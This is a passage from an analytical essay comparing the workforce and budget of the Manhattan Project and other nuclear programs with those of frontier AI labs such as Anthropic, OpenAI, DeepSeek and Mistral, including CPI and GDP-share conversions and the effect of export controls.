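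Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies that unusual people can overcome, as Nie did, and that states can move along the spectrum. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the Soviet Union succeeded because its leaders happened to respect their scientists, and China because a good general happened to be in charge, then the type of state predicts less than Hymans suggests. The narrower claim, that bad management ruins technical programs, holds up much better against this criticism. It also applies to Iraq before 1987, when the program's bad manager seems to have been a scientist.

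Outside pressure is the most obvious rival explanation. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, exactly when the record turns from success to failure, and suppliers became more careful about what they sold. Hymans thinks this explains only part of the change. The data aren't enough to tell whether he is right, because the kind of country seeking a bomb also changed. Most early programs belonged to industrial powers and most later ones to developing countries, while allies such as Japan didn't seek a bomb. Michael Chase, in the same roundtable, noted that advanced American allies would be among the most likely to succeed quickly if they ever tried.

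Military strikes have a mixed record of stopping weapons programs. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq began its dedicated weapons project the following year, so the attack may have hastened the project. Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian site seems to have stopped the project there. The Gulf War and its aftermath ended Iraq's program after nine years. China took at least that long to build a bomb, so it is unclear whether Iraq would eventually have succeeded.

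Foreign help is the most disputed explanation. Fuhrmann has argued elsewhere that civilian nuclear aid spreads the ability to make weapons. Hymans thinks that well-run programs gain a lot from foreign help, while badly run ones gain much less or are even harmed by it. In Yugoslavia, cooperation with other countries gave the best scientists a way to emigrate. By the time President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, the people who could have built it had left. Fuhrmann struggled to think of another country where this happened. Hymans cites a statistical study by Alexander Montgomery to support his view.

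The remaining factor is political will. Fuhrmann finds it hard to explain the speed of the Manhattan Project without the war, and suggests that Brazil lost interest as its region became safer. Hymans replies that France got a bomb in six years even though its leaders wavered. The Soviet case supports Fuhrmann, because Soviet leaders had good intelligence for years and did little with it, then built an enormous industry in four years once they felt threatened. Political will affects a program's size directly too, because a frightened government will pay for more people to save time.

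### Tacit knowledge

Another argument against relying on headcounts concerns the skill of individual workers. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but hardly anyone could teach someone else to ride with only a list of instructions.

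A state therefore can't get this knowledge by stealing documents. If every experienced designer retired without training a successor, the skill would disappear, and anyone who wanted nuclear weapons again would have to repeat much of the original invention. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could, in a limited sense, uninvent the bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the loss of such knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

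Mackenzie and Spinardi's best-known evidence is the Soviet copy of the American bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, they note that a spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. The British also tried to copy it and took even longer.

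This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union had to build a whole industry in a country the war had devastated. That would have taken years even with the best designers in the world.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes a clearer case from the United States, which opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its staff were capable, had enough money and materials, and could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed. Inexperience wasn't the only reason, since they were also trying unfamiliar designs.

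Dennis estimates that the United States had only about 50 fully experienced weapon designers at the height of the Cold War, and says that it took roughly ten years to train one. In a headcount, they count the same as any 50 clerks. Their departure would barely change a laboratory's total staff, but it could set the work back by a decade. The few people at AI labs who have led a large training run may matter in the same way, although their field is too young for anyone to have had ten years to learn it.

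MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is compatible with bomb programs needing large staffs. Physicists at first expected the work at Los Alamos to be easy, and one future Nobel laureate advised a colleague not to bother joining. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Machinists and metalworkers, as well as designers, held tacit knowledge.

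The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink. Dennis gives the example of a common method for copying DNA, which at first only a few gifted technicians could make work and which now runs on a machine that any laboratory can buy. A simple first weapon requires less judgment than the advanced ones the 50 American designers worked on. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device fairly quickly, and think that South Africa did so to some extent. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a program but does not stop it.

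### Why the small programs were small

Coming later can't be the main reason that some bomb programs stayed small, because the Soviet Union was also a latecomer, with a stolen description of the finished bomb, and it built one of the largest programs of all. Latecomers did have some advantages. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they didn't have to pay for several competing methods at once, as the Manhattan Project had. South African scientists also learned from nuclear work in European and American laboratories, according to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

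Buying equipment explains even less. Iraq was among the most successful buyers, but its staff still had to learn to run the equipment. Libya tried to buy an entire weapons program from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design and some fissile material from China in 1982, but by Hymans's dates it still needed about eight more years. Purchases can replace some factory workers, but not the people who know how to use the equipment.

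The size of a program depended more on how many weapons the state wanted and how soon it wanted them. South Africa planned to build seven, which its leaders meant to reveal if the country came under threat, to make Western governments step in. This required only a few weapons and no great hurry, so one small plant and one small team could supply them over a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a bomb as fast as possible and a steady supply afterward, so they had to build huge plants before anyone was sure how to run them.

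A program's size therefore depends as much on its goals and deadline as on the difficulty of the technology. The Soviet and Manhattan Project workforces are both poor guides to what a first bomb requires. South Africa's weapons team is a better guide, if one includes the uranium plant and the state behind it.

As far as anyone knows, no organization other than a government has acquired nuclear weapons, although the economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1982 that one might acquire a few in that decade or the next. A private group might conceivably recruit 230 capable people, but a national arms company lent staff to South Africa's 230, and a government enrichment plant supplied their material.

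## Which workers to count and how to convert the money

The 24-to-1 staffing gap between the Manhattan Project and Anthropic has the same flaw as a comparison with South Africa's 230 weapons staff. In both cases, the smaller count leaves out whole layers of the work. A fair comparison requires splitting both kinds of project into the same layers and deciding how many to count.

### Matching the layers

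| Layer | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI | In the 125,310? | In Anthropic's 5,300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core design team | Los Alamos, perhaps 4,000 people including soldiers and support staff | Anthropic's technical teams, about 3,000 | Civilians only | Yes |
| Production of the scarce input | Plant operators at Oak Ridge and Hanford, most of the 68,928 people in operations and research in May 1945 | Chip designers, chip factories and their equipment makers, and data center operators | Yes | No |
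| Plant construction | About 90,000 builders in April 1944 | Builders of data centers and chip factories, including more than 6,000 a day at Abilene | Yes | No |
| Power | The Tennessee Valley Authority, plus a power plant at K-25 | Utilities, and gas plants that serve data centers | K-25's plant only | No |
| Raw materials | Uranium ore from the Belgian Congo and Canada, graphite, fluorine | Silicon, copper, industrial gases | Mostly not | No |

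The usual comparison therefore includes three layers of the Manhattan Project and part of a fourth, but only one layer of AI plus a sales force. The core design teams, the only layer in both counts, are about the same size.

Even the wartime count did not follow the layers consistently. The Manhattan District history charts employment at a Houdaille-Hershey plant in Decatur, Illinois, which made parts for K-25, and lists it among the places that laid people off as the war ended. But it treats Chrysler, which also made equipment for K-25, as one of several manufacturers for which District work was a small part of output. In October 1944, a walkout over maintenance workers' pay hit Chrysler and 32 other plants around Detroit, which suggests how closely such a supplier was tied to ordinary industry.

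The District's records thus tend to follow a sensible rule of tracking a supplier's workers closely when the supplier exists for the project. Under that rule, the builders at Abilene are comparable to the Decatur workers, and Nvidia's engineers to Chrysler's. But the rule can't settle the AI comparison by itself, because an AI lab gets its scarcest input from companies that, like Chrysler, don't exist for the project, while the Manhattan Project made its own.

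### Three counting boundaries

The narrowest count includes only direct employees, and by that count Anthropic and the Manhattan District are close to equal in size. Anthropic has 5,300 employees. The District's direct employees were the Army's own staff, since private firms and universities employed nearly everyone else. Atomic Archive compares the District to a large construction company that bought sites, awarded contracts and hired subcontractors. The District's military staff never exceeded about 5,700, which is the sum of the highest limit on officers and the highest number of enlisted people, though these came at different times. The District also had civilian office workers, so its true total was somewhat higher.

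That result is useful only for judging how hard the organization is to manage. A chief executive with 5,300 employees has to recruit them, pay them and keep them from leaking secrets, while suppliers manage their own workers. The direct count badly understates Groves's management job, because the Army also supervised contractors' pay and helped them find workers.

A wider boundary includes everyone paid from the project's budget, directly or through a supplier. This boundary is the right one for asking what a lab costs and who could afford it. By the spending-based estimates above, it covers about 250,000 people for the Manhattan Project and between 55,000 and 265,000 for OpenAI, including OpenAI's own staff. With this boundary, the 24-to-1 gap shrinks to at most five to one and may disappear.

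This boundary counts suppliers in proportion to what the lab buys, which makes sense only if they exist and are willing to sell. If they refused, a lab that had been buying a tenth of Nvidia's chips would need a complete design team, a complete chip factory and the machines inside it, not just a tenth of Nvidia's engineers.

The widest boundary includes everyone whose work the project would have to recreate without its suppliers. This is the relevant count for a government that wants to build frontier AI alone. The 164,000 people at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are only a rough guide to it. Many of them work on chips for phones and cars, so a project that wanted only AI chips could do without them. But the figure leaves out workers at memory makers, server assemblers and the specialist firms that supply ASML with lenses and lasers. The workers left out probably outnumber those the project could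 do without, though no one seems to have counted them.

Moving from the second boundary to the third changes the figures less for the Manhattan Project than for an AI lab, because the project had already built most of what it needed. It would have had to replace its ore suppliers, its equipment makers and some of its electricity, while an AI lab would have to replace nearly everything.

### What happens when a market closes

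In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Dutch government had already withheld permission for ASML to sell its most advanced machines there. The Commerce Department has revised its rules several times since, sometimes loosening them.

The controls did not change how many people a Chinese lab needed on its own staff. A team that could train a model on Nvidia's chips in September 2022 had the same skills in November. Before the controls, a Chinese lab was in much the same position as an American one, and it could pay foreign companies whose employees did the work further up the supply chain. Afterward, China had to develop its own substitutes for anything it could no longer buy, including chip designs, competitive factories to make the chips, and eventually the machines for those factories. The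 widest boundary, which is hypothetical for an American lab, therefore partly describes the work China had to do.

It is only partial because the market never closed completely. Chinese companies had stocks of older chips, could rent computers abroad and could buy the weaker chips that the rules allowed. They also started with a large electronics industry. The requirement lies between the second and third boundaries and shifts whenever the US government changes the rules.

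The Soviet bomb program needed tens of thousands of miners because it lacked the foreign ore that the United States had secured. American labs could face a similar shortage. Nearly all of their best chips come from Taiwan, and Berg and Ho note that a war over the island would make it less likely that Nvidia could supply a national AI project at the time a government might most want one.

### The cost in consumer prices

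Money needs converting before it can be compared across eight decades. The simplest method scales the old cost by the rise in prices:

cost today = cost then × (price index today ÷ price index then)

The usual choice is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, which averaged 17.6 in 1944 and was about 324 at the end of 2025. Consumer prices rose roughly another 3 percent over the first three quarters of 2026, judging by a related index in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and the two previous quarterly releases. That would put the consumer price index near 334.

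Converting each year's spending separately to today's dollars gives about $33 billion for the Manhattan Project through August 1945 and about $41 billion through the end of 1946. The press often cites about $35 billion, which falls in this range. Spending peaked in 1944 at $939 million, or about $18 billion today.

The converted cost depends heavily on the choice of price index. Brookings multiplied wartime dollars by 11.4 to express them in 1996 dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) used the GDP price index and multiplied by only about 10 to reach 2008 dollars, although prices had risen by about a third between 1996 and 2008. In the same year's dollars, the Brookings conversion is about 50 percent higher.

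Consumer prices are also an odd measure for reactors and enrichment plants, because they track what households buy. Wages are an alternative. In July 1945, Hanford paid common laborers $1.00 to $1.10 an hour and most skilled maintenance workers between $1.50 and $2.00. Average hourly earnings in American private industry were $38.10 in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), which republishes official statistics. If the whole $2.19 billion had gone on labor, the same hours at today's average wage would cost $42 billion if the 1945 workers earned $2.00 an hour, or $83 billion if they earned $1.00. This is a loose estimate because the project spent much of its money on materials, but it suggests that consumer prices understate what a similar effort would cost now.

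### The cost as a share of the economy

A GDP-share conversion restates a past cost as the amount that would be the same share of GDP today. It measures how much a country gave up for the project, and does this much better than a price index.

The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending. A note to its table dates that peak to 1946. The date must be a mistake, because monthly figures posted by a reader under Wellerstein's article show spending of only $281 million in 1946, and only the 1944 total is large enough to reach 0.4 percent of GDP.

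Berg and Ho convert the 0.4 percent to about $122 billion a year, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. GDP has grown since. In current dollars it rose at annual rates of 8.3, 4.2, 5.8, 8.0 and 6.2 percent over the next five quarters, according to releases from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, two of which are available as reposts such as CTASC's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*. Each annual rate applied for only three months, so the total growth was about 8 percent, which brings GDP to about $33 trillion. American output in 1944 was about $225 billion, so:

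share of GDP in 1944 = $939 million ÷ $225 billion = 0.42 percent

equivalent today = 0.42 percent × $33 trillion = about $138 billion

Doing this for every year from 1942 to 1946 and adding up the shares gives almost exactly 1 percent of one year's output, or about $330 billion today. That is eight times the $41 billion we get by adjusting the same spending for consumer prices. The figures differ because the American economy is about eight times as large as it was during the war, even after inflation, so spending $41 billion in today's money would be a much smaller burden now than it was then.

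A third way to convert the money is by share of the federal budget. The federal government now spends about $7 trillion a year, and 1 percent of that is $70 billion. But the Congressional Research Service's two percentages imply that federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP in the Manhattan Project's wartime peak year, so 1 percent of the budget was a heavier commitment then than it would be in peacetime.

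As a share of GDP, no single lab's spending has yet matched the Manhattan Project's. OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026 came to an annual rate of about $84 billion, or 0.25 percent of GDP, and Anthropic's came to $58 billion, or 0.18 percent. Their combined share of 0.43 percent is almost exactly the Manhattan Project's share in 1944. If we adjust for consumer prices instead, the Manhattan Project's busiest year cost about $18 billion, so OpenAI's annual rate is more than four times as high and Anthropic's more than three times.

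The Apollo figures show that the choice of what to include affects budgets as much as headcounts. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak at 0.4 percent of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's, while Berg and Ho use 0.8 percent. Much of the difference arises because Berg and Ho counted all of NASA's spending, while the Congressional Research Service counted only the moon program, which received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966. NASA itself has published two totals for Apollo, $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion, probably because its analysts disagreed about which flights and studies belonged to the program.

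### Workers as a share of the labor force

The same method works for people. The labor force during the Manhattan Project was 53 to 56 million, according to historical statistics that Wellerstein consulted, so the project's peak workforce of 125,310 was about 0.23 percent of it. Money Tracker Daily gives 6.9 million unemployed people in November 2026 at an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, which implies a labor force of about 172 million. The same share today would be nearly 400,000 people.

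This conversion widens the original contrast to about 75 workers on the scaled-up Manhattan Project for each Anthropic employee. It also makes turnover look larger. The roughly 485,000 people who passed through the project by the end of the war were about 0.9 percent of the labor force, equivalent to more than 1.5 million people now.

The wartime base is somewhat misleading because it excludes the armed forces, which had more than 11 million members by 1944 and were the project's main rival for young workers. Including them would lower the project's share to about 0.19 percent and its modern equivalent to about 330,000.

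Shares are most useful for comparing countries of different sizes. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people in total worked on the Soviet bomb, or about 0.35 percent of a population of around 170 million. That is close to the 0.4 percent of Americans who worked on the Manhattan Project. The method suits AI less well because many of the people who make an American lab's chips live in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Dividing their number by the American labor force gives a poor measure of the strain on American employers.

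### What a Manhattan-scale budget would buy

Berg and Ho wanted to estimate what the United States could do if the government started an AI project that pooled private companies' compute and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They used the larger of the two shares, 0.8 percent, which came to $244 billion a year in mid-2025.

For their first estimate, they started from that budget and assumed three years of spending, with 80 percent going to hardware and each dollar buying 30 percent more computing power every year. A mid-2025 chip could perform about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price. If the project ran all its chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, using a less precise number format that doubles that speed, it could train a model with about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

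As a check, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies and assumed that one organization controlled all the chips. That gave about 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, lies between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, and they estimate that it is about two years ahead of the existing trend.

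Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average and about 24 times what the wartime lines into Oak Ridge could carry. Berg and Ho thought the project could get enough power. Developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, the generating plant might cost only $8 billion, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority. The Manhattan Project had a similar right to priority for supplies.

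The budget was based on the Apollo program's share of GDP and the check on what companies were already on course to buy, yet both gave similar amounts of compute. So by 2025 the market was heading for Apollo's scale without a national project. It has since gone well past that scale. Four technology companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, about three times Berg and Ho's annual budget, though not all of it on AI or in the United States.

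So a government trying to match the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would now add a modest amount to what private companies spend. It could help mainly by pooling compute, which Berg and Ho estimate would by itself bring the largest training run forward by about a year. They acknowledge that a bigger budget can't remove every delay, because researchers have to run smaller experiments before committing a whole cluster to one run. They don't account for how such large chip orders would affect prices.

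### Differences that conversion can't remove

Annual spending is a better basis than total spending for comparing AI companies with the Manhattan Project. Totals favor whichever effort lasts longer, and AI companies hope to continue indefinitely, while the Manhattan Project ended. The same problem arises in a Congressional Research Service comparison of the bomb and moon programs with federal research on energy technology. In 2008 dollars, the energy program had cost $118 billion over 35 years, compared with $98 billion over 14 years for Apollo and $22 billion over five years for the Manhattan Project. But the energy program never took more than 0.1 percent of GDP in a year, and most people regard it as the least successful of the three.

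Annual rates are also an imperfect basis for comparison, because today's ratios compare the Manhattan Project at its known peak with AI at an unknown point in its growth. The Manhattan Project's spending was 70 percent lower two years after its peak, while AI spending was still rising in late 2026.

Who pays also matters. Planners first estimated that the bomb would cost about $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it ended up costing about 15 times that. An overrun on that scale would bankrupt most companies. The War Department could continue because congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding in February 1944, while nearly everyone else in Congress knew nothing about the project. The government was also the only customer, so the project didn't need to find buyers.

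Labs earn revenue that offsets their costs, whereas taxpayers bore the whole cost of the bomb. Anthropic took in more than its adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026, so by that measure its customers were covering the whole effort. OpenAI's adjusted loss ran at an annual rate of about $44 billion, or 0.13 percent of GDP, less than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak share. Gross costs are the right measure of how many people and chips the work ties up, but losses are more relevant to the burden on funders. Measured by losses, frontier AI has been a much smaller burden than the bomb.

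Because AI labs sell products, they spend money on running finished models for users as well as developing new ones. Running them accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

Finally, the Manhattan Project was a single national effort, while the frontier AI labs are competing firms. Groves also paid for duplicate work, but he could move staff and partly enriched uranium between plants when it helped. OpenAI and Anthropic can't share experimental results or spare chips this way. If five labs each run the same failed experiment, the industry's total spending includes it five times. That total is therefore a poor estimate of what one coordinated project would cost. A single lab's spending is too low an estimate if the lab learns from its rivals' published work and hires their researchers.

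### The ratios

In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI figure is larger. The fourth column compares numbers of people directly and money after adjusting for consumer price inflation. The last column compares people as shares of the American labor force and money as shares of GDP. Money figures are annual rates. Those for the Manhattan Project are for 1944, except in the Los Alamos row, which uses average spending from April 1943 to the end of 1945.

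| Boundary | AI | Manhattan Project | Ratio, people or consumer prices | Ratio, share of labor force or GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the usual contrast) | Anthropic's 5,300 employees | 125,310 contractors' workers | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Direct employees: people | Anthropic's 5,300 employees | Up to 5,700 Army staff | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Direct employees: money | Anthropic's personnel costs, $6.3 billion | Los Alamos, $27 million | 12 | 1.5 |
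| Everyone the budget pays: people | OpenAI, 55,000 to 265,000 | About 250,000 | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.07 to 0.3 |
| Everyone the budget pays: money | OpenAI's adjusted costs, $84 billion | $939 million | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Everyone the budget pays: money | Anthropic's adjusted costs, $58 billion | $939 million | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Everyone to recreate: people | Three chip companies, 164,000 | About 250,000 | 0.7, probably more | 0.2, probably more |
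| Whole industry: people | At least 365,000 | About 250,000 | At least 1.5 | At least 0.5 |
| Whole industry: money | Four companies' capital spending, about $730 billion | $939 million | 41 | 5.3 |

The table has no money figure for the third boundary because nobody has published a credible estimate of the cost of rebuilding the chip supply chain from scratch. The Los Alamos row is rough because half of the laboratory's budget went on buildings and equipment, and because Anthropic's personnel costs include sales staff and pay in shares.

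Nearly all the ratios for a single lab fall below 1 when adjusted for the growth of the economy and the labor force. The exception is the cost of the laboratory itself, where a modern AI company spends far more per person than Los Alamos did. The AI industry as a whole uses more than five times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP but may use only about half the project's share of the labor force, because so much of the money buys expensive machines that relatively few people make.

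## Whether DeepSeek and Mistral show that a small lab is enough

The single-lab figures in those ratios come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are large partly because they are successful. Much smaller labs also release strong models. The most famous is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million. If a company that small can reach the frontier, a lab may not need thousands of employees and tens of billions of dollars.

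### How small the small labs are

DeepSeek had never employed more than 200 people before it began a hiring drive in June 2026, according to a person close to the company quoted in Jiang (2026), "What does DeepSeek's largest expansion since its founding mean?" (title translated). It released V4, its main model of 2026, before the drive, so it built the model with no more than 200 employees. More than half of them worked on algorithms. Over a hundred people could share one technical document and see what everyone else was doing, which would be hard with Anthropic's technical staff of 3,000.

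Even if DeepSeek had employed 200 people from its founding in July 2023, it would have used only about 600 person-years by the summer of 2026. Los Alamos used about 4,700 by August 1945, and South Africa's weapons team used roughly 2,000.

"DeepSeek will expand to 1,000 people this year" (Baijing Lab, 2026, title translated) gives staff numbers for two other Chinese developers. Moonshot AI has about 300 people and did not add more after its Kimi K3 model became a hit. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, reported 883 employees in its 2025 share prospectus. The best-known small lab outside China is Mistral, a French company that three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in 2023.

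| Lab | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | At most 200 until June 2026; reported target of 1,000 for the year | About $23 billion raised in 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | About 300 in September 2026 | More than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in cash at the end of 2025 |
| Z.ai | 883 in 2025; perhaps 1,000 in 2026 | $216 million spent on research compute in a year |
| Mistral | Three founders in 2023; a few hundred people by 2025 | €3 billion raised in September 2026 |

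The Moonshot cash figure comes from a letter to staff that Chinese media reported, so it is probably out of date. But it already came to about $5 million per employee, so these labs are expensive even though they have few people.

### DeepSeek's published costs

The $5.6 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which prices chip time by the GPU-hour (one AI chip running for one hour). DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules.

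| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on bulk text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the model into a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so 2.788 million GPU-hours comes to about 57 days. The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. The total covers only the official training run and, according to the report, excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It therefore fits the definition of a training-run cost almost exactly, and DeepSeek never presented it as the cost of developing V3.

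The 5,000 GPU hours for V3's post-training look especially low because DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its own R1 models. The figure doesn't appear to include the GPU time spent developing that model. DeepSeek had also tested two of V3's main design features in its previous model, V2.

The low cost of the final run was still an achievement. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which saves much computation. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than more precise ones. They scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them, which was particularly useful because the H800's links are slow. The run never failed badly enough for them to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

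A rough calculation shows how unusual this efficiency was. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

operations = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a sixth of what GPT-4 needed 21 months earlier. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, matching GPT-4 after 21 months would also take about a sixth of the computation. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but by much less than the headlines implied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar argument in January 2025. He had an interest in playing down a competitor, but Epoch's estimate supports his argument.

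DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature* put the cost of training R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, at $294,000, based on 147,000 GPU-hours at the same $2 per hour. But R1 starts from V3, so the two together cost about $5.9 million, still not counting salaries or failed experiments.

### The hardware behind those costs

In January 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers and the chips in them had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much as V3's final training run. The firm believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and the weaker H20s. The estimate works out to a plausible $32,000 per chip, including its share of the server.

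The number of chips is much less certain than the price. SemiAnalysis relied on its own knowledge of the supply chain, and outsiders can't check its count. Nvidia has disputed part of it, saying that DeepSeek used H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek also shared its chips with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, helped start, so High-Flyer may have used some of them for financial work. But even 10,000 chips would have cost about $320 million at the same price.

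The two sums are compatible, because a company can own many more chips than it uses for one run. V3's cluster was about 4 percent of 50,000 chips. The other figures in this table differ because they count different parts of the same work.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Turning V3 into R1 | $294,000 | Published hours, assumed rent |
| V3's final training | $5.6 million | Published hours, assumed rent |
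| V3's final training and the research compute behind it | $25 million to $58 million | Share of research compute that final runs took at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai |
| Buying the 2,048 chips | About $61 million | Assumed price of $30,000 each |
| All of the hardware available to DeepSeek | About $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis's estimate |

The highest figure is more than 5,000 times the lowest. The third row is probably the fairest estimate of V3's compute, although it assumes that DeepSeek experimented about as much as the other labs did. It excludes salaries. If DeepSeek's 200 people had cost $200,000 each, one year's payroll would have been $40 million, about seven times the cost of the final run.

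Such a small company could afford all this because the fund High-Flyer supported it from the start. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Its researchers did not have to raise money or find customers, so the company needed very few people for anything but research. South Africa's small weapons team had similar backing from the state.

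### DeepSeek's expansion in 2026

DeepSeek is no longer a cheap operation. Its first funding round raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang personally. A second round in the autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion, according to press reports cited in Guo (2026), "DeepSeek's second funding round closes: who are the 31 investors?" (title translated).

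Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* notes that DeepSeek has not released details of the second round, but official registration records support the reported figures. The records show that the investors' holding company owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, close to the 17.1 percent implied by the reported figures (105.5 billion out of 615.5 billion).

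The two rounds together come to about $23 billion, roughly 70 percent of what the Manhattan Project cost through August 1945 in today's consumer prices and about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in seven months. DeepSeek has raised this money rather than spent it, but it evidently expects to need a lot. The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled its target partway through the second round because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and it wanted protection in case an AI bubble burst (summarized in Yang 2026, "Details of DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan funding," title translated). State investors provided about 27 percent of the second round, up from 2 percent of the first.

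DeepSeek's hiring has been just as abrupt. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026) reported that the company announced the plan in June. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) reported that the 33 advertised positions included jobs building a data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. In September the head of one team advertised about 150 openings at once, nearly as many as the company's entire staff a few months earlier. An investor told Baijing Lab that the target for the year was 1,000 people.

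That team makes DeepSeek's harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Its head, Cui Tianyi, said the volume of data and the number of training jobs, tests and users were all growing so fast that engineers had to rewrite the systems behind them (Liu, 2026, "DeepSeek is hiring on a large scale again", title translated). Cui mainly wanted engineers with two to ten years of experience. DeepSeek is also trying to catch up on post-training, which Baijing Lab says Liang once considered work for bigger companies.

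DeepSeek's chip plans have grown even more than its staff. Liu relays an unconfirmed report that the company will install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at Ulanqab, mainly to run its models for users. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has commented. By Huawei's published specification, each chip has about half the top speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so 160,000 would equal about 80,000 H100s. That would be nearly 40 times V3's cluster but about 5 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

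Zimubang (2026), in "After the big expansion, where does DeepSeek go?" (title translated), argues that a lab that makes a breakthrough at low cost cannot necessarily keep competing at low cost. Research judgment and efficient engineering may be enough for one strong model, but serving large numbers of users also takes a steady supply of chips and staff to keep the systems working. DeepSeek linked a cut in the price of its V4-Pro model to shipments of Huawei's new chips, and it later raised some of its prices by as much as 11 times. A shortage of compute seems to have limited what it could offer more than a shortage of ideas did.

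DeepSeek's growth is weaker evidence about what it takes to train a model. Much of the new work is on products and customers, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the people building a data center will mostly support services that V3's developers didn't have to provide at this scale. DeepSeek made V3, R1 and V4 before any of this hiring.

### Mistral's growth

Mistral started with much less than DeepSeek because it had no hedge fund behind it. It raised €105 million in June 2023, weeks after its founding, and quickly became known for small, efficient models that anyone could download and run. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the chip-equipment maker ASML. A year later it raised another €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, at a valuation above €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

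Mistral also began to buy its own machines. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data center, as Laurent (2026) reported in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*. That comes to about $60,000 per chip, presumably including the servers. The order was for nearly seven times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3.

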